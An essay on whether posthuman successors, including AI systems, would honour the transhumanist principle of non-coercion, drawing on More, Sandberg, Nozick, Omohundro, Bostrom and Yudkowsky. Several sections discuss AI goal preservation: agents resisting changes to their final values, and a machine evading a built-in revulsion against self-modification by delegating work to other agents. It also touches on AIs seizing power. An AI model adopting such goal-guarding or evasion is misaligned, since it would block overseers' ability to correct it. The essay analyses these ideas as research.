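# The transhumanist principle of non-coercion and whether post-human successors would honour it

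## The non-coercion principle and the successors it would bind

Transhumanists hold that people can and should use technology to end ageing and to greatly expand human intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003), a guide to the movement's views published by the World Transhumanist Association, presents the current human species as an early phase of a longer development. Many transhumanists hope that later phases will include posthumans, beings descended from or made by humans, with capacities that greatly exceed those of any present human. Many also accept the principle of non-coercion, which forbids forcing or threatening people either to change their bodies or minds or to stay as they are. In the FAQ's version, individuals may remain unenhanced or become enhanced, and other people respect either choice.

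The writers who framed this principle were thinking mostly of governments, doctors and fellow citizens. A successor, meaning any posthuman that comes to hold more power than unenhanced humans (people who keep roughly today's capacities), could override a refusal far more easily. The movement recognises this problem, and the FAQ has a separate entry on the threat to unaugmented humans. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes a stronger warning from the bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, who expect posthumans to view ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter". Bostrom replies that transhumanists would also call murder and enslavement atrocities, but deny that either is a likely result of inheritable changes that improve health, memory or lifespan. He may well be right about modest enhancements. He is more concerned about a machine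 able to destroy humanity, and grants that building one without a thorough risk analysis and adequate safety features could count as a crime against humanity.

### Three versions of More's principles

According to Bostrom's history, the philosopher Max More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense, and in 1992 he and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute, named for a metaphorical opposite of entropy. In version 2.6 of *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) declares coercion "unacceptable to us" whether its purpose is the good of the whole or the protection of the individual, the two justifications a well-meaning power would most naturally give. His stated reason is that compulsion "breeds ignorance" and weakens the connection between what people choose and what happens to them, which in his view destroys personal responsibility.

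In the 1996 text, More calls for resistance to people who use the coercive power of the state to impose their own judgments about which self-experiments are safe. He describes societies as evolving away from democracy, as well as from feudalism and authoritarianism, towards a network of autonomous agents whose plans the market coordinates. In this context, the ban on coercion is mostly a claim against regulators by people who want to transform themselves. More does ask his readers to let others live as they choose, but the benevolence he recommends extends to "all those who respect our rights", which makes it conditional on others' good behaviour.

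Two years later, More (1998) repeated the sentence about coercion word for word in version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles*, but changed the text around it. He replaced the heading "Spontaneous Order" with "Open Society", which Bostrom reads as More distancing himself from libertarianism. The call to resist coercion no longer singles out the state and applies to anyone who tries to impose such judgments. More adds that self-direction "applies to everyone", so the principle requires respecting other people's self-direction and using rational discussion in place of "coercion or manipulation". Extropians who want to improve others may do so only by voluntary means. These additions matter more here than the repeated sentence, because a duty to respect everyone's self-direction covers how a posthuman should treat weaker beings, which a complaint against state interference does not.

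The 1998 text had "we" deciding in what ways to change or to stay the same. More (2003), in *Principles of Extropy*, version 3.11, extends that freedom to each individual but narrows the ban to coercion of "mature, sound minds outside the realm of self-protection". Among humans both qualifications are sensible, since parents restrain small children and people defend themselves against attackers. They look less safe when the stronger party is a successor. The FAQ describes transhumanists who hope to rise as far above human genius as humans stand above other primates, and a mind at that height might sincerely doubt that an ordinary adult is mature in the relevant sense. More does not say how maturity would be tested or who would judge it. Unenhanced humans with nuclear weapons, or with the means to build a rival machine, could also pose a real danger to a successor, and More does not say how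 much coercion the exception for self-protection would then excuse.

### The Declaration and its drafts

More also contributed to the movement's best-known joint statement, *The Transhumanist Declaration*. Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998) first drafted it, and the board of the organisation Humanity+ adopted a modified version in March 2009. The 2009 text does not contain the word "coercion". Its sixth clause says that policy makers should respect autonomy and individual rights, and its eighth favours allowing individuals "wide personal choice over how they enable their lives", with examples from memory aids to cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. This is weaker than More's sentence, because other considerations might outweigh a preference for wide choice. Every example also concerns someone who wants a technology, so a person who wants to be left alone has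 to rely on the general words about autonomy.

Earlier wordings stated the right to enhance oneself more firmly. *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, a draft that circulated in March 1998, advocated "the moral right for those who so wish" to extend their mental and physical capacities and to improve their control over nature. A later wording, which Bostrom reprinted in the journal version of his history and dated to 2002, kept the moral right, added reproductive capacities, and replaced control over nature with people's control over their own lives. By 2009, wide personal choice had replaced the moral right. Neither the 2002 wording nor the 2009 one states a duty not to enhance people against their will, though "those who so wish" comes close to implying it.

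The draft's seventh clause said that most transhumanists believe in individual freedom "as a matter of fact", while transhumanism in itself was politically neutral. On a mailing list during the drafting, a correspondent who signed as T0Morrow objected that the rest of the document already implied hostility to any movement that banned scientific research, and proposed saying only that transhumanism supports no particular politician, party or platform. Bostrom (1998) offered to redraft, and the 2002 wording keeps the substance of the proposal. The draft treated belief in individual freedom as something most transhumanists happened to share, so a successor could endorse the draft without sharing that belief.

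The 2009 text advocates the well-being of all sentience, including any future artificial intellects. It treats them as beings whose welfare counts, but no clause gives them duties towards humans. In the third article of the later Transhumanist Bill of Rights, humans, sentient artificial intelligences, cyborgs and other advanced life forms all "agree to uphold morphological freedom". The wording is quoted here from an article by the Center for Genetics and Society, a critic of the movement. Most of the parties to that agreement do not exist yet, so it can record only what its human authors hope they will accept.

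### Morphological freedom as a negative right

Morphological freedom is the claimed right to modify one's own body, or to refuse modification. Anders Sandberg, who helped draft the Declaration, gave the fullest early defence of this right in *Morphological Freedom* (2001). He argues that people have a right to life and a right to seek happiness, but can exercise neither unless they are free to act. Freedom to act means little if someone else controls their bodies, because anyone who can threaten a person's body can dictate what that person does. He concludes that people who have freedom and a right to their bodies also have a right to change their bodies. He then extends the argument to the brain, because he holds that freedom of thought implies freedom of brain activity and that no line divides body from mind.

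The result is a negative right, which protects against interference but creates no claim to help. If Sandberg wants green skin, nobody may stop him and nobody has to pay for it. The same right forbids others to force a change on him. Sandberg thinks the freedom to change and the freedom to refuse change support each other politically. He argues that a rule that only protects people from unwanted procedures will lose support as the procedures become familiar and less feared, while a rule that also protects access will keep the backing of everyone who wants to use them. The argument is a good one for a society in which the same citizens might want either freedom, but its force among successors is less clear. Beings that finished transforming themselves long ago would still have an interest in access to further changes, but they might have no practical interest in anyone's right to remain a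 present-day human.

Sandberg imagines a health official who could save money by curing disabled people, many of whom have made the disability part of their self-image and do not want the cure. Forcing them to accept it would violate the right. But Sandberg thinks a ban on compulsory treatment would not be enough, because the official could still call those who refuse irresponsible and wasteful of public money. He therefore also wants legal protection against discrimination and a public ethic of tolerance. Unenhanced humans in a world run by successors would be in much the same position and would need the same additional protection.

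Sandberg limits his case to informed, consenting adults. He sets aside mentally ill people, "pre-persons" and deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems as cases in which volition becomes problematic, and adds that every ethical system has messy borderlands. That limit is reasonable for an argument about medicine and law in 2001, but it leaves out the case at issue for successors. The FAQ says many transhumanists want control over their own desires, moods and mental states, and someone who can rewrite those can also rewrite whatever made them respect other people's choices. Consent offers little guidance here, because the procedure changes the motives that lead someone to give or withhold it. A successor could also change an unenhanced man's motives so that he afterwards asked for enhancement, and it would then have his consent to everything except the first change.

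### What counts as coercion

None of these texts defines coercion, and a successor that wished to obey them would need a definition. The usual starting point in philosophy is Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969). Roughly, Nozick holds that one person coerces another by threatening to make the consequences of an action worse for her in order to prevent it, if she then refrains at least partly to avoid those consequences. This account depends on distinguishing threats from offers, which Nozick does by comparing a proposal with a baseline, the normal or expected course of events. A proposal is a threat if it would make someone worse off than the baseline for refusing, and an offer if it would make her better off than the baseline for complying.

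Suppose a haulage firm wants its night drivers to use an alertness tablet. If the manager promises a bonus to drivers who take it, he makes an offer, and a driver who declines is no worse off than before. If he says that drivers who refuse will lose shifts, he makes a threat. But suppose the firm has for months withheld overtime pay it owes, and the manager promises to release the money to anyone who takes the tablet. This is an offer compared with what the driver has learned to predict, but a threat compared with what the firm owes her. Nozick recognised that the "expected" course of events can mean either the predicted one or the morally required one, and suggested that when the two differ, the baseline is the one the recipient would prefer. That makes the manager's promise a threat, which seems right.

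The baseline becomes the main difficulty when one party controls nearly everything. Suppose successors own the power stations and tell a town of unenhanced humans that it will have electricity if its people accept neural implants. If the town has always received electricity, or has a right to it, this is a threat. If neither is true, a successor could describe the proposal as a generous offer and deny coercing anyone. How far a promise not to coerce protects unenhanced humans therefore depends on a prior view of what successors owe them, which the promise does not supply.

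A person can also be changed without being threatened. A surgeon who alters a sleeping patient's brain threatens nobody, so the principle must also forbid force. A much more capable mind might also talk people into being changed. More addresses this in his versions from 1998 onwards by ruling out manipulation, but he does not say where manipulation begins when one party understands the other far better than the other understands itself.

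### Hughes and other dissenters from the extropian form

Transhumanists who agree that people should control their own bodies disagree about what that principle forbids. The clearest contrast with More is the sociologist James Hughes, who set out what he calls democratic transhumanism in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). According to Bostrom's summary, Hughes combines transhumanism with social democratic economics and liberal cultural politics, and argues that the best posthuman future requires safe technologies, access for everyone and respect for each individual's right to control their own body. He therefore gives governments a much larger role than extropians allow, both in regulating for safety and in spreading the benefits beyond a wealthy or technically adept elite.

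Hughes regards regulators as necessary for a good outcome, whereas More, in his 1996 text, resists them as coercers. Hughes can accept that regulation coerces and still hold that some of it is worth having. A successor that inherited Hughes's version of the principle could, in good faith, forbid an unenhanced human an unsafe modification or tax her to pay for someone else's modification. A successor that inherited More's 1996 version could in good faith do neither, though both would say that they respected bodily self-determination.

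Other positions are further from More's. David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, is a hedonistic utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the balance of pleasure over suffering. He proposes to abolish suffering in humans and other animals by redesigning the systems that motivate them. A utilitarian can value non-coercion as a means, and usually will among humans, but animals cannot consent to a redesign, and under utilitarianism alone their lack of consent is not decisive. Julian Savulescu argues that prospective parents choosing among embryos should select the child with the best expected life, and he explicitly allows persuading parents but not coercing them. Some philosophers who favour enhancement have even defended compulsory moral enhancement. Anyone forecasting whether the principle will survive therefore has to specify whose version they mean.

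### Three grounds for the principle

The reasons that transhumanists give fall into three groups, and they hold up differently when power becomes very unequal.

- **Self-ownership.** Each person owns his or her body and mind, so interference without consent wrongs the owner whatever its effects. Sandberg links morphological freedom to this idea and credits More with developing it. He treats the right as one that no social circumstances can override. The argument does not depend on how strong or clever the owner is. It does depend on successors agreeing that unenhanced humans are owners in the relevant sense.

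- **Competent adults judge their own good best.** People differ in what makes them happy, and outsiders see little of it. Sandberg adds a point about error: individuals may go wrong as often as governments, but an individual's mistake stays local while a central power's mistake reaches everyone. More likewise denies that any group of experts could understand an economy and society "composed of other individuals like themselves", as he put it from 1998 on. The last three words carry much of the weight, because a successor would not be an individual like the people whose lives it was arranging, and it might predict what would satisfy them better than they could. What remains is Sandberg's argument about the reach of central mistakes, and an argument that choosing for oneself has worth apart from choosing well.

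- **Mutual advantage.** Peaceful dealing pays. The 1996 text has extropians learn the benefits of cooperation from game theory and take the long view that suits people who expect to live indefinitely, and its reading list includes David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, the best-known modern attempt to derive morality from bargains among self-interested parties. In 2003 More called acting for mutual benefit "an effective strategy". A strategy is only as good as the situation it suits, and this one supposes that the other party has something to give or some way to retaliate.

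A person can hold the principle on all three grounds at once, and More appears to. Among people of similar abilities, all three grounds support the same conduct, so nobody needs to ask which one they are relying on. A successor might find that only self-ownership still gave it a reason to leave unenhanced humans alone.

### Who the successors might be

Bostrom's FAQ lists three ways a posthuman could come about. An enhanced person would start as a biological human and accumulate many changes through genetic engineering, drugs, neural interfaces or advanced nanotechnology. An upload would be a human mind run on a computer, made by scanning the brain in enough detail to reconstruct its network of neurons and then emulating that network. An artificial intelligence would be synthetic from the beginning.

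These successors differ in where their values come from. Enhanced people begin with their existing values and could keep them through every change or lose them at any point. Bostrom describes successful uploading as leaving memory and personality intact, so an upload should begin with the values of the person scanned. Transhumanists disagree about whether that person has survived, but the answer does not affect the copy's initial values. An artificial intelligence has no human predecessor from whom to inherit values. The FAQ warns that a carelessly or maliciously designed superintelligence could have goals indifferent or hostile to human welfare, and that one built to serve a single person or a small group would also be a disaster.

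Even successors who begin as people have to hold the principle from the start. Bostrom put the World Transhumanist Association's membership at about 3,000 in the mid-2000s. Nothing ensures that the first person to become vastly more capable than everyone else will come from that group or will have heard of More.

### Keeping, counting and acting

Whether successors would honour the principle involves three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether they would still hold that nobody may force or threaten others into changing or staying the same. For an artificial intelligence, this includes whether it would acquire the principle at all. The second is whether they would count unenhanced humans among those the principle protects. The third is whether they would act on the principle when they would lose something by doing so.

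A successor that dropped the principle might coerce both its equals and its inferiors. One that kept it but did not count unenhanced humans could follow it scrupulously among its peers while managing people much as a considerate farmer manages a herd. One that kept it and counted them might still break it under temptation and regret it afterwards. There is some reason to think even committed transhumanists might drop the principle, because their texts encourage revising principles. More's principles "continue to evolve" in the 1996 version and are not "final, unalterable statements" in the 1998 one. They also present people who choose their values reflectively as a model. The 1996 text describes posthumans as "self-programming".

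The three chances multiply:

P(honour) = P(keep) × P(count, given keep) × P(act, given keep and count)

Suppose, for illustration, that each probability is 0.8. The product is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so three individually reassuring answers give about even odds overall. If the answer to one question were certainly yes, the product would rise only to 0.64. For an overall probability of 0.9, each would have to be about 0.965.

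These figures cover successors that comply because they accept the principle. Others might leave unenhanced humans alone because coercing them would take a lot of resources or provoke other powerful parties. If such incentives secured compliance in half of the remaining cases, they would add half of 0.488, or 0.244, and bring the total to about 0.76. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the one half, like the 0.8s, is only an illustration. On these numbers, though, incentives would account for nearly a third of the cases in which unenhanced humans went uncoerced, and those humans would be safe only as long as the incentives lasted.

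## The view that minds keep the values they start with

A transhumanist who is committed to non-coercion and expects to become posthuman has a reason to keep that commitment. If she wants a world without coercion, she does not want her later self to coerce people, so she should refuse any enhancement that would remove the commitment. Writers on artificial intelligence have generalised this reasoning into an argument for goal preservation, the tendency of agents to protect their current final values (the things they want for their own sake) from change. If the argument holds, successors who start with the principle of non-coercion will probably keep it.

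### Why an agent would refuse to change its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, Omohundro starts with a system that takes whatever actions it expects to serve its goal best. Once the system is capable enough, those actions include rewriting its own software. It will want changes that make it learn faster, because they will help it for the rest of its existence. But a change that subtly alters its goal will also last, and may make the system behave badly, by the standard of its present goal, for just as long. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from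 an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. The system can judge possible changes only by its present goal, so it will study its own workings carefully and reject changes that would set its later self against that goal.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if its future self still has them, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to those goals. He thinks this reason is in a sense more fundamental than survival for software agents, because a program that can copy itself does not need any particular copy to survive as long as some copy pursues the goal. The idea remains standard, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists final goal preservation among the goals that writers commonly expect almost any kind of agent to have.

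Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals, since an intelligent agent will constantly revise its subgoals as it learns. The argument therefore does not cover people who accept non-coercion only as a means to mutual advantage or, like a utilitarian, to happiness. They could drop the principle without changing their final goals.

The best-known illustration comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the version given in *Preference stability*, an article on the forum LessWrong, someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does and refuses it, because he expects that it would lead him to commit murders and he regards that as bad. He decides by his present values, even though he might be quite content with the murders after taking the pill.

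In the example, Gandhi wants people not to be murdered, which is a wish about what happens in the world. People often treat non-coercion instead as a rule about their own conduct. A man who swallows a pill that will make him a tyrant next year coerces nobody by swallowing it, so the rule alone does not forbid this. He has Gandhi's reason to refuse only if he also cares whether coercion happens later. Most people who accept the principle presumably do care, but a designer could build a successor that checked each of its actions against a rule and ignored what its later versions would do.

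Omohundro and Bostrom both describe cases in which an agent would change its final goals on purpose. Omohundro treats his as oddities, but some of Bostrom's fit transhumanists rather well. In one, an agent has goals about its own goals, such as a wish to become more compassionate. More's principles recommend deliberate self-revision of this kind, so a successor who followed them might rewrite a value that an AI with simpler goals would keep. In another, an agent deletes part of its goals because storing and processing that part takes too many resources for something it will hardly ever use. Successors who seldom met unenhanced humans might delete their concern for them in this way, though only if storage took enough resources for so small a saving to matter. Bostrom also suggests that an agent that wants others to trust it may adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let them verify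 this. That would help unenhanced humans who had obtained a promise from a successor that wanted their trust.

### The exchange of 1999

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued about the stability of values on the Extropians mailing list nine years before Omohundro's paper. The discussion began with proposed additions to an FAQ on controlling posthuman minds. Billy Brown suggested giving such minds a thorough understanding of, and respect for, tolerant human moral codes. On 24 February 1999 Bostrom replied that understanding was not enough and that "the will must also be there". He wanted these minds' fundamental values to include respect for human rights, much as most people fundamentally value their children's welfare. For less advanced machines, such as household robots, he favoured cruder safeguards that would make certain sequences of actions impossible.

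Yudkowsky doubted that superintelligences would have goals at all. He regarded goal systems as an accident of human mental design. Bostrom answered that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action, and that even a military commander without emotions has to know what outcome he is trying to achieve.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky then disagreed about whether fundamental values last. Bostrom held that people revise their lesser values in light of more fundamental ones but do not deliberately change the fundamental ones, apart from one special case involving mind scans. Yudkowsky thought this was wrong, because people switch fundamental values whenever they change religion. His own had gone from "eat and sleep and survive" to serving humanity, then to bringing about a Singularity (the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence), and finally to doing what is right. He expected "do what is right" to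 last a long time in an AI, but did not believe that goals from what he called an "arbitrary" design would survive into the superhuman stage. He separately objected that installing loyalty in a mind is itself coercive.

Bostrom replied that he had never denied that fundamental values change, only that people rationally choose the change. He gave puberty as an example of a change nobody chooses. He also thought that ideological values are often a person's official policy and not what really drives them, since few people would accept torment and death for the values they profess. Finally, he argued that when two supposedly fundamental values conflict, a person has to settle on a weighted combination of them, which shows that neither was fundamental on its own.

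Yudkowsky asked why the conflict that Bostrom described would not arise in one of his AIs. He denied that any part of a mind both stays fixed and has the highest priority in choosing goals. Bostrom answered with an imaginary robot, RatioBot, that exists on a computer screen. It has a long list that assigns a value to every possible state of its world, and it looks ten moves ahead for the best state it can reach. A cleverer model adds a module that looks further ahead and sets subgoals. The subgoals change with circumstances, but the list, which contains the robot's fundamental values, does not. Bostrom conceded that an AI of roughly human ability might still redefine its values unless their structure was very clear. By 4 March Yudkowsky was insisting that this would happen whatever anyone did to prevent it, while Bostrom called it an open question.

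Bostrom's replies are good, but they make his claim less useful for predicting what an enhanced person would do. Most people who profess non-coercion hold it as an ideological value, so by his own account it may be their official policy and not what motivates them. And if puberty can change fundamental values without anyone's rational choice, a drug or an implant might too. He also argued that a New Age believer who gives up healing crystals has corrected a factual mistake, not changed a value. That seems right, but the belief that adults judge their own good best is also largely factual, so a successor that gave it up could begin to override people's choices without changing any of its fundamental values.

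In 1999 Yudkowsky expected an AI's specific goals to wear away whatever its designers did, but by about 2006 he had moved close to Bostrom's position. He argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code need not have any motive to change its motives, and that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder. On this later view, a machine with the wrong goals would protect those too, so the danger lies in the goals it starts with.

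### A hundred small upgrades

Unlike RatioBot, an enhanced person has no explicit list, but gradual self-enhancement still looks like the most favourable case for a human principle to survive. The person begins with working human values, so nobody has to specify them for a machine. An upload would also begin with them, but Bostrom warned in 2012 that the uploading process, or later enhancement, could easily corrupt inherited values. Small upgrades seem to reduce that risk. Before each one, a person who still has her old values decides whether to go ahead. If an upgrade makes her more willing to override other people's refusals, her friends may notice and persuade her to reverse it while she is only a little more capable than they are.

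Suppose, however, that each upgrade keeps 99% of the strength of her commitment to non-coercion. After two upgrades she has 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98% of it. After a hundred she has

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

so 37% is left. She would have passed the halfway point at the sixty-ninth upgrade. No single step would look alarming, because each self would differ from the one before by only 1%. What she then did would depend on the temptations she met. If her original commitment could outweigh a benefit of up to 100 units from coercing someone, the final one could outweigh a benefit of only 37. The same figure applies if the commitment is something she either has or lacks: when each upgrade carries a separate 1% risk of removing it, the chance that it survives all hundred is again 37%.

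The calculation assumes that every error weakens the commitment. If an upgrade were as likely to strengthen it by 1% as to weaken it by 1%, the changes would mostly cancel, and after a hundred upgrades she would usually have between about 90% and 110% of the original strength. The result depends on whether upgrades consistently weaken the commitment. They might, since people are likely to choose upgrades that make them more effective, and a strong reluctance to override others can make a person less effective. Even then, if each upgrade kept 99.9% of the commitment, about 90% would remain after a hundred.

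An agent that understood all this could compare itself with its original values, not just with its previous version, and refuse to go below some level. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains why that may be difficult. Gandhi would refuse the murder pill even for $1 million, but someone offers him the same sum for a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by only 1%. He would still be a pacifist, and the money could save lives, so he accepts. Perhaps he would be willing to take five such pills and stop at 95% of his original pacifism. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95%, so he cares slightly less about pacifism than the original did and may find 90% acceptable. If each version of Gandhi is comfortable with a successor 5% more willing to murder, he eventually kills people.

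Nobody in this story is mistaken about what a pill does. Each Gandhi judges the next pill by his present values, as he should under the argument for goal preservation. Pacifism still disappears, because each Gandhi also wants something else and will give up a little pacifism to get it. Goal preservation rules out changes that look bad on balance to the agent making them, but a small loss of one value may look worthwhile.

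Alexander's remedy is a Schelling fence, a conspicuous stopping point that the agent commits in advance to defend. Before taking any pills, Gandhi could swear to stop at five. If he did not trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend to destroy if he took a sixth. One reader of the post suggested that Gandhi should instead foresee the whole sequence and treat taking the first pill as a decision to take them all. That protects his pacifism, but it makes him refuse a first pill that would have been nearly harmless by itself.

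Fences are probably harder to build for someone who becomes more capable at every step. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro considered giving a machine a revulsion against changing its own code, but thought it would look for ways round the revulsion, such as building other agents to do the forbidden computations. A later self who wanted a sixth upgrade might get round an earlier self's oath just as easily. The friend with the valuables is a better safeguard, but he would need to remain strong enough to carry out the threat and clever enough to know when the fence had been crossed. The wording of the principle also matters, because "Never coerce anyone" marks an obvious stopping point, while More's 2003 version, with its qualifications about maturity and self-protection, leaves each new self to decide where to stop.

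### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Some philosophers doubt that instrumental reasoning favours keeping one's goals as strongly as Omohundro and Bostrom suppose. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby neglect a necessary means to any goal it has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She does not press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and stops on the second, when she no longer has it. She therefore never neglects the means to a goal she has at the time.

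A critic replied, in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting it painted. This reply seems correct for an agent that cares about the finished wall. Another participant put the difference in terms of two quantities that an agent might try to maximise:

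E[Σ V₀(sₜ)] or E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, V₀ stands for the agent's present values, Vₜ for its values at time t, and E for the expected total. An agent that maximises the first quantity judges the whole future by its present values, so it refuses the murder pill. An agent that maximises the second judges each moment by the values it has then, so it would adopt goals that are very easy to satisfy. The participant thought people are mostly of the first kind and that AI systems probably will be too, citing experiments on current systems.

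Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it assumes something about what the agent is like, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion about almost any capable agent. The point is fair, but it matters less for enhanced people than for machines, because a person who wants others to remain free after she has changed already judges the future by her present values.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the general claim with decision theory. He imagines an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices would then be more likely than their alternatives. He finds that the agent is biased towards preserving its desires, as Bostrom conjectured, but finds no such bias towards survival or acquiring resources. An agent whose only goal is to press a button as often as possible would be an exception if each press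 replaced that goal with a different one, because it could not pursue the goal without losing it. Gallow's result supports goal preservation as a tendency, which leaves plenty of room for particular successors to be exceptions.

### Missing values and mistaken upgrades

Even a perfect tendency to preserve goals protects only the goals an agent already has. An AI that wanted only paperclips would resist having respect for persons added to its aims, for the same reason that Gandhi resists the murder pill. A defender of the argument can accept this and conclude that designers must install the principle before the machine can resist, which is roughly what Bostrom proposed in 1999. If the successors are enhanced humans, the choice of whom to enhance first becomes very important. A successor would also keep any limits and biases in its original values. In the 1999 exchange, Bostrom said he wanted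 everyone to have the chance to flourish and to live as long as they liked, but that if he had to choose, he would favour his friends and loved ones over people he had not met. A posthuman who preserved those values exactly would also preserve the favouritism.

Agents may also misjudge what an upgrade will do. Gandhi knows what his pill does, but someone considering a new kind of brain implant may not know what it will do. *Preference stability* acknowledges that less advanced agents, though willing to take a safe upgrade, might be unable to tell which changes to themselves would preserve their preferences. Omohundro's answer is that the agent will study itself in detail before changing anything. This is sensible advice for a machine with readable code, but it helps humans less because they do not know their own values very precisely. Bostrom admitted in 1999 that he knew his own only approximately,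 and in 2012 he suggested that people often let their values drift because they are unsure what those values are.

A cautious person could still postpone any upgrade whose effects she did not understand, or try it in a reversible form. But the self that approves an upgrade is less capable than the one that results, and may be unable to foresee what a better mind will conclude. The later self might also find that its new picture of the world no longer contains the things the old value was about, a problem known as an ontological crisis. Reversibility helps only if the changed self agrees to go back, or if someone else can make it go back. Making it go back would be coercive unless she had consented to this before the upgrade.

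### Evolved minds have no single goal

The argument is easiest to state for an agent with one utility function, which it can inspect and guard. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that living things have such a function. In this account, values began as substitutes for natural selection. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids the poison, so its sense of taste does the selecting that death would otherwise do. Evolution added more of these internal selectors, among them hormones, pain, fear, attachment, learned associations and social norms. They work on different problems over different timespans, and in Heylighen's view nothing combines them into a single score. When they conflict, the brain settles the matter through something like a discussion among them.

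If Heylighen is right, an enhanced person has no master list like RatioBot's to protect. An upgrade could keep all her values and still change what she does by altering how much influence each one has. A treatment that reduced anxiety, for instance, might also weaken the fear of blame that had helped stop her from bullying people. She could still sincerely say she believed in non-coercion. Her starting values would also include some that nobody would want a successor to keep. Heylighen holds that natural selection gave social animals a drive to dominate rivals, and a procedure that preserved human values would preserve that drive too.

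Heylighen thinks that AI systems based on large language models, by contrast, have preferences acquired from human text but no inherent drive to survive or dominate, and that their intelligence depends on human values they absorbed along with human knowledge. He therefore rejects, at least for these systems, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He also rejects the idea that capable agents of all kinds would converge on the same instrumental goals, arguing that no physical computer could calculate a realistic utility function. His reasoning counts against the prospect of machines seizing power to protect an alien goal, but it also removes much of the reason to expect machines to protect a good one.

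But an agent does not need a complete utility function to refuse the murder pill. Gandhi presumably had many values that he never combined into a score, and several of them would have given him reason to refuse it. A mind with many partly independent values can recognise a drastic change and reject it. It will probably be bad at noticing a slight shift in the balance among those values, though, and losses of that kind would accumulate over the hundred upgrades.

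Omohundro also replies that self-improving minds will not stay as inconsistent as evolution left them. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can waste all her resources travelling in circles, and others can exploit her. He expects a mind that can inspect itself to remove such inconsistencies until it behaves as if it had a single utility function. Bostrom is more doubtful, pointing out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent who never meets an exploiter loses little from some incoherence, at least in its beliefs, and that removing it takes effort. If Omohundro is right, removing inconsistencies would itself put the principle of non-coercion at risk. In 1999 Bostrom advised replacing conflicting values with a weighted sum. An enhanced person who followed this advice might turn a rule against coercing anyone into one weight among many, which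 a large enough benefit could outweigh. She would then have a reason to protect the weighted version.

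## The view that better reasoning leads to non-coercion

Goal preservation can protect the principle of non-coercion only in minds that already hold it. Moral convergence, the hypothesis that sufficiently capable reasoners would arrive at the same moral views, promises more. If it is true, a machine that began with no interest in anyone's consent could come to respect consent by thinking, and an enhanced person who had lost her commitment over a hundred upgrades could recover it in the same way. The argument for expecting this of successors runs as follows:

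1. There are moral truths, or requirements of reason that bind anyone who reasons at all.
2. Greater intelligence makes a mind better at finding them.
3. A mind that finds them will want to act on them.
4. They include respect for other people's choices about their own bodies and minds.
5. So successors far more intelligent than present humans will not force or threaten people into changing, or into staying as they are.

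Writers have defended different parts of this view. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that there are moral truths, that humans have some ability to find them, and that these truths are broadly liberal. The philosopher Steve Petersen argues that a superintelligence might reason its way to ethics and act accordingly. Some followers of Immanuel Kant, notably Christine Korsgaard, hold that anyone who acts on a consistent policy is already committed to morality, which would supply both moral truths and the motive to act on them. David Chalmers writes in *The Singularity* (2010) that if values are independent of intelligence, as David Hume thought, people will have to constrain a machine's values themselves. If Kant was right, Chalmers writes, people will be less able to constrain those values, but the more rational the machine is, the better its values will be.

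### Huemer and the spread of liberal values

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that the spread of liberalism is evidence for moral realism, the view that some things are objectively right or wrong and that people can sometimes know which. He defines liberalism as a broad outlook that recognises the moral equality of persons, respects individual dignity, and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. The world has moved towards it on many issues at once. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Slavery, which Aristotle and the Bible both accepted, is now illegal in every country. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that liberalism is correct and that people have slowly been discovering this, much as they discovered the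 age of the Earth.

The process he describes needs only the few people in every period who are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice an error in the prevailing norms. John Locke saw that it was wrong to persecute other religions, but still refused to tolerate atheists, because he thought oaths could not bind them. Once Locke's position became ordinary, later reformers could extend toleration further. If this is how moral progress works, a mind with better judgment and fewer biases than any human reformer should progress further and faster.

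Other explanations fit the same history. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suggest three in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. There may have been a single wave of liberal change that could easily have gone another way, for instance if Germany had won the Second World War. Industrial economies may reward liberal societies, or global trade may give countries reasons to conform. Many countries gave up slave trading under British pressure, so their abolitions are weaker evidence for the view than independent discoveries would be. None of the three gives much reason to expect the trend to continue among successors, whose economy might have no use for human labour.

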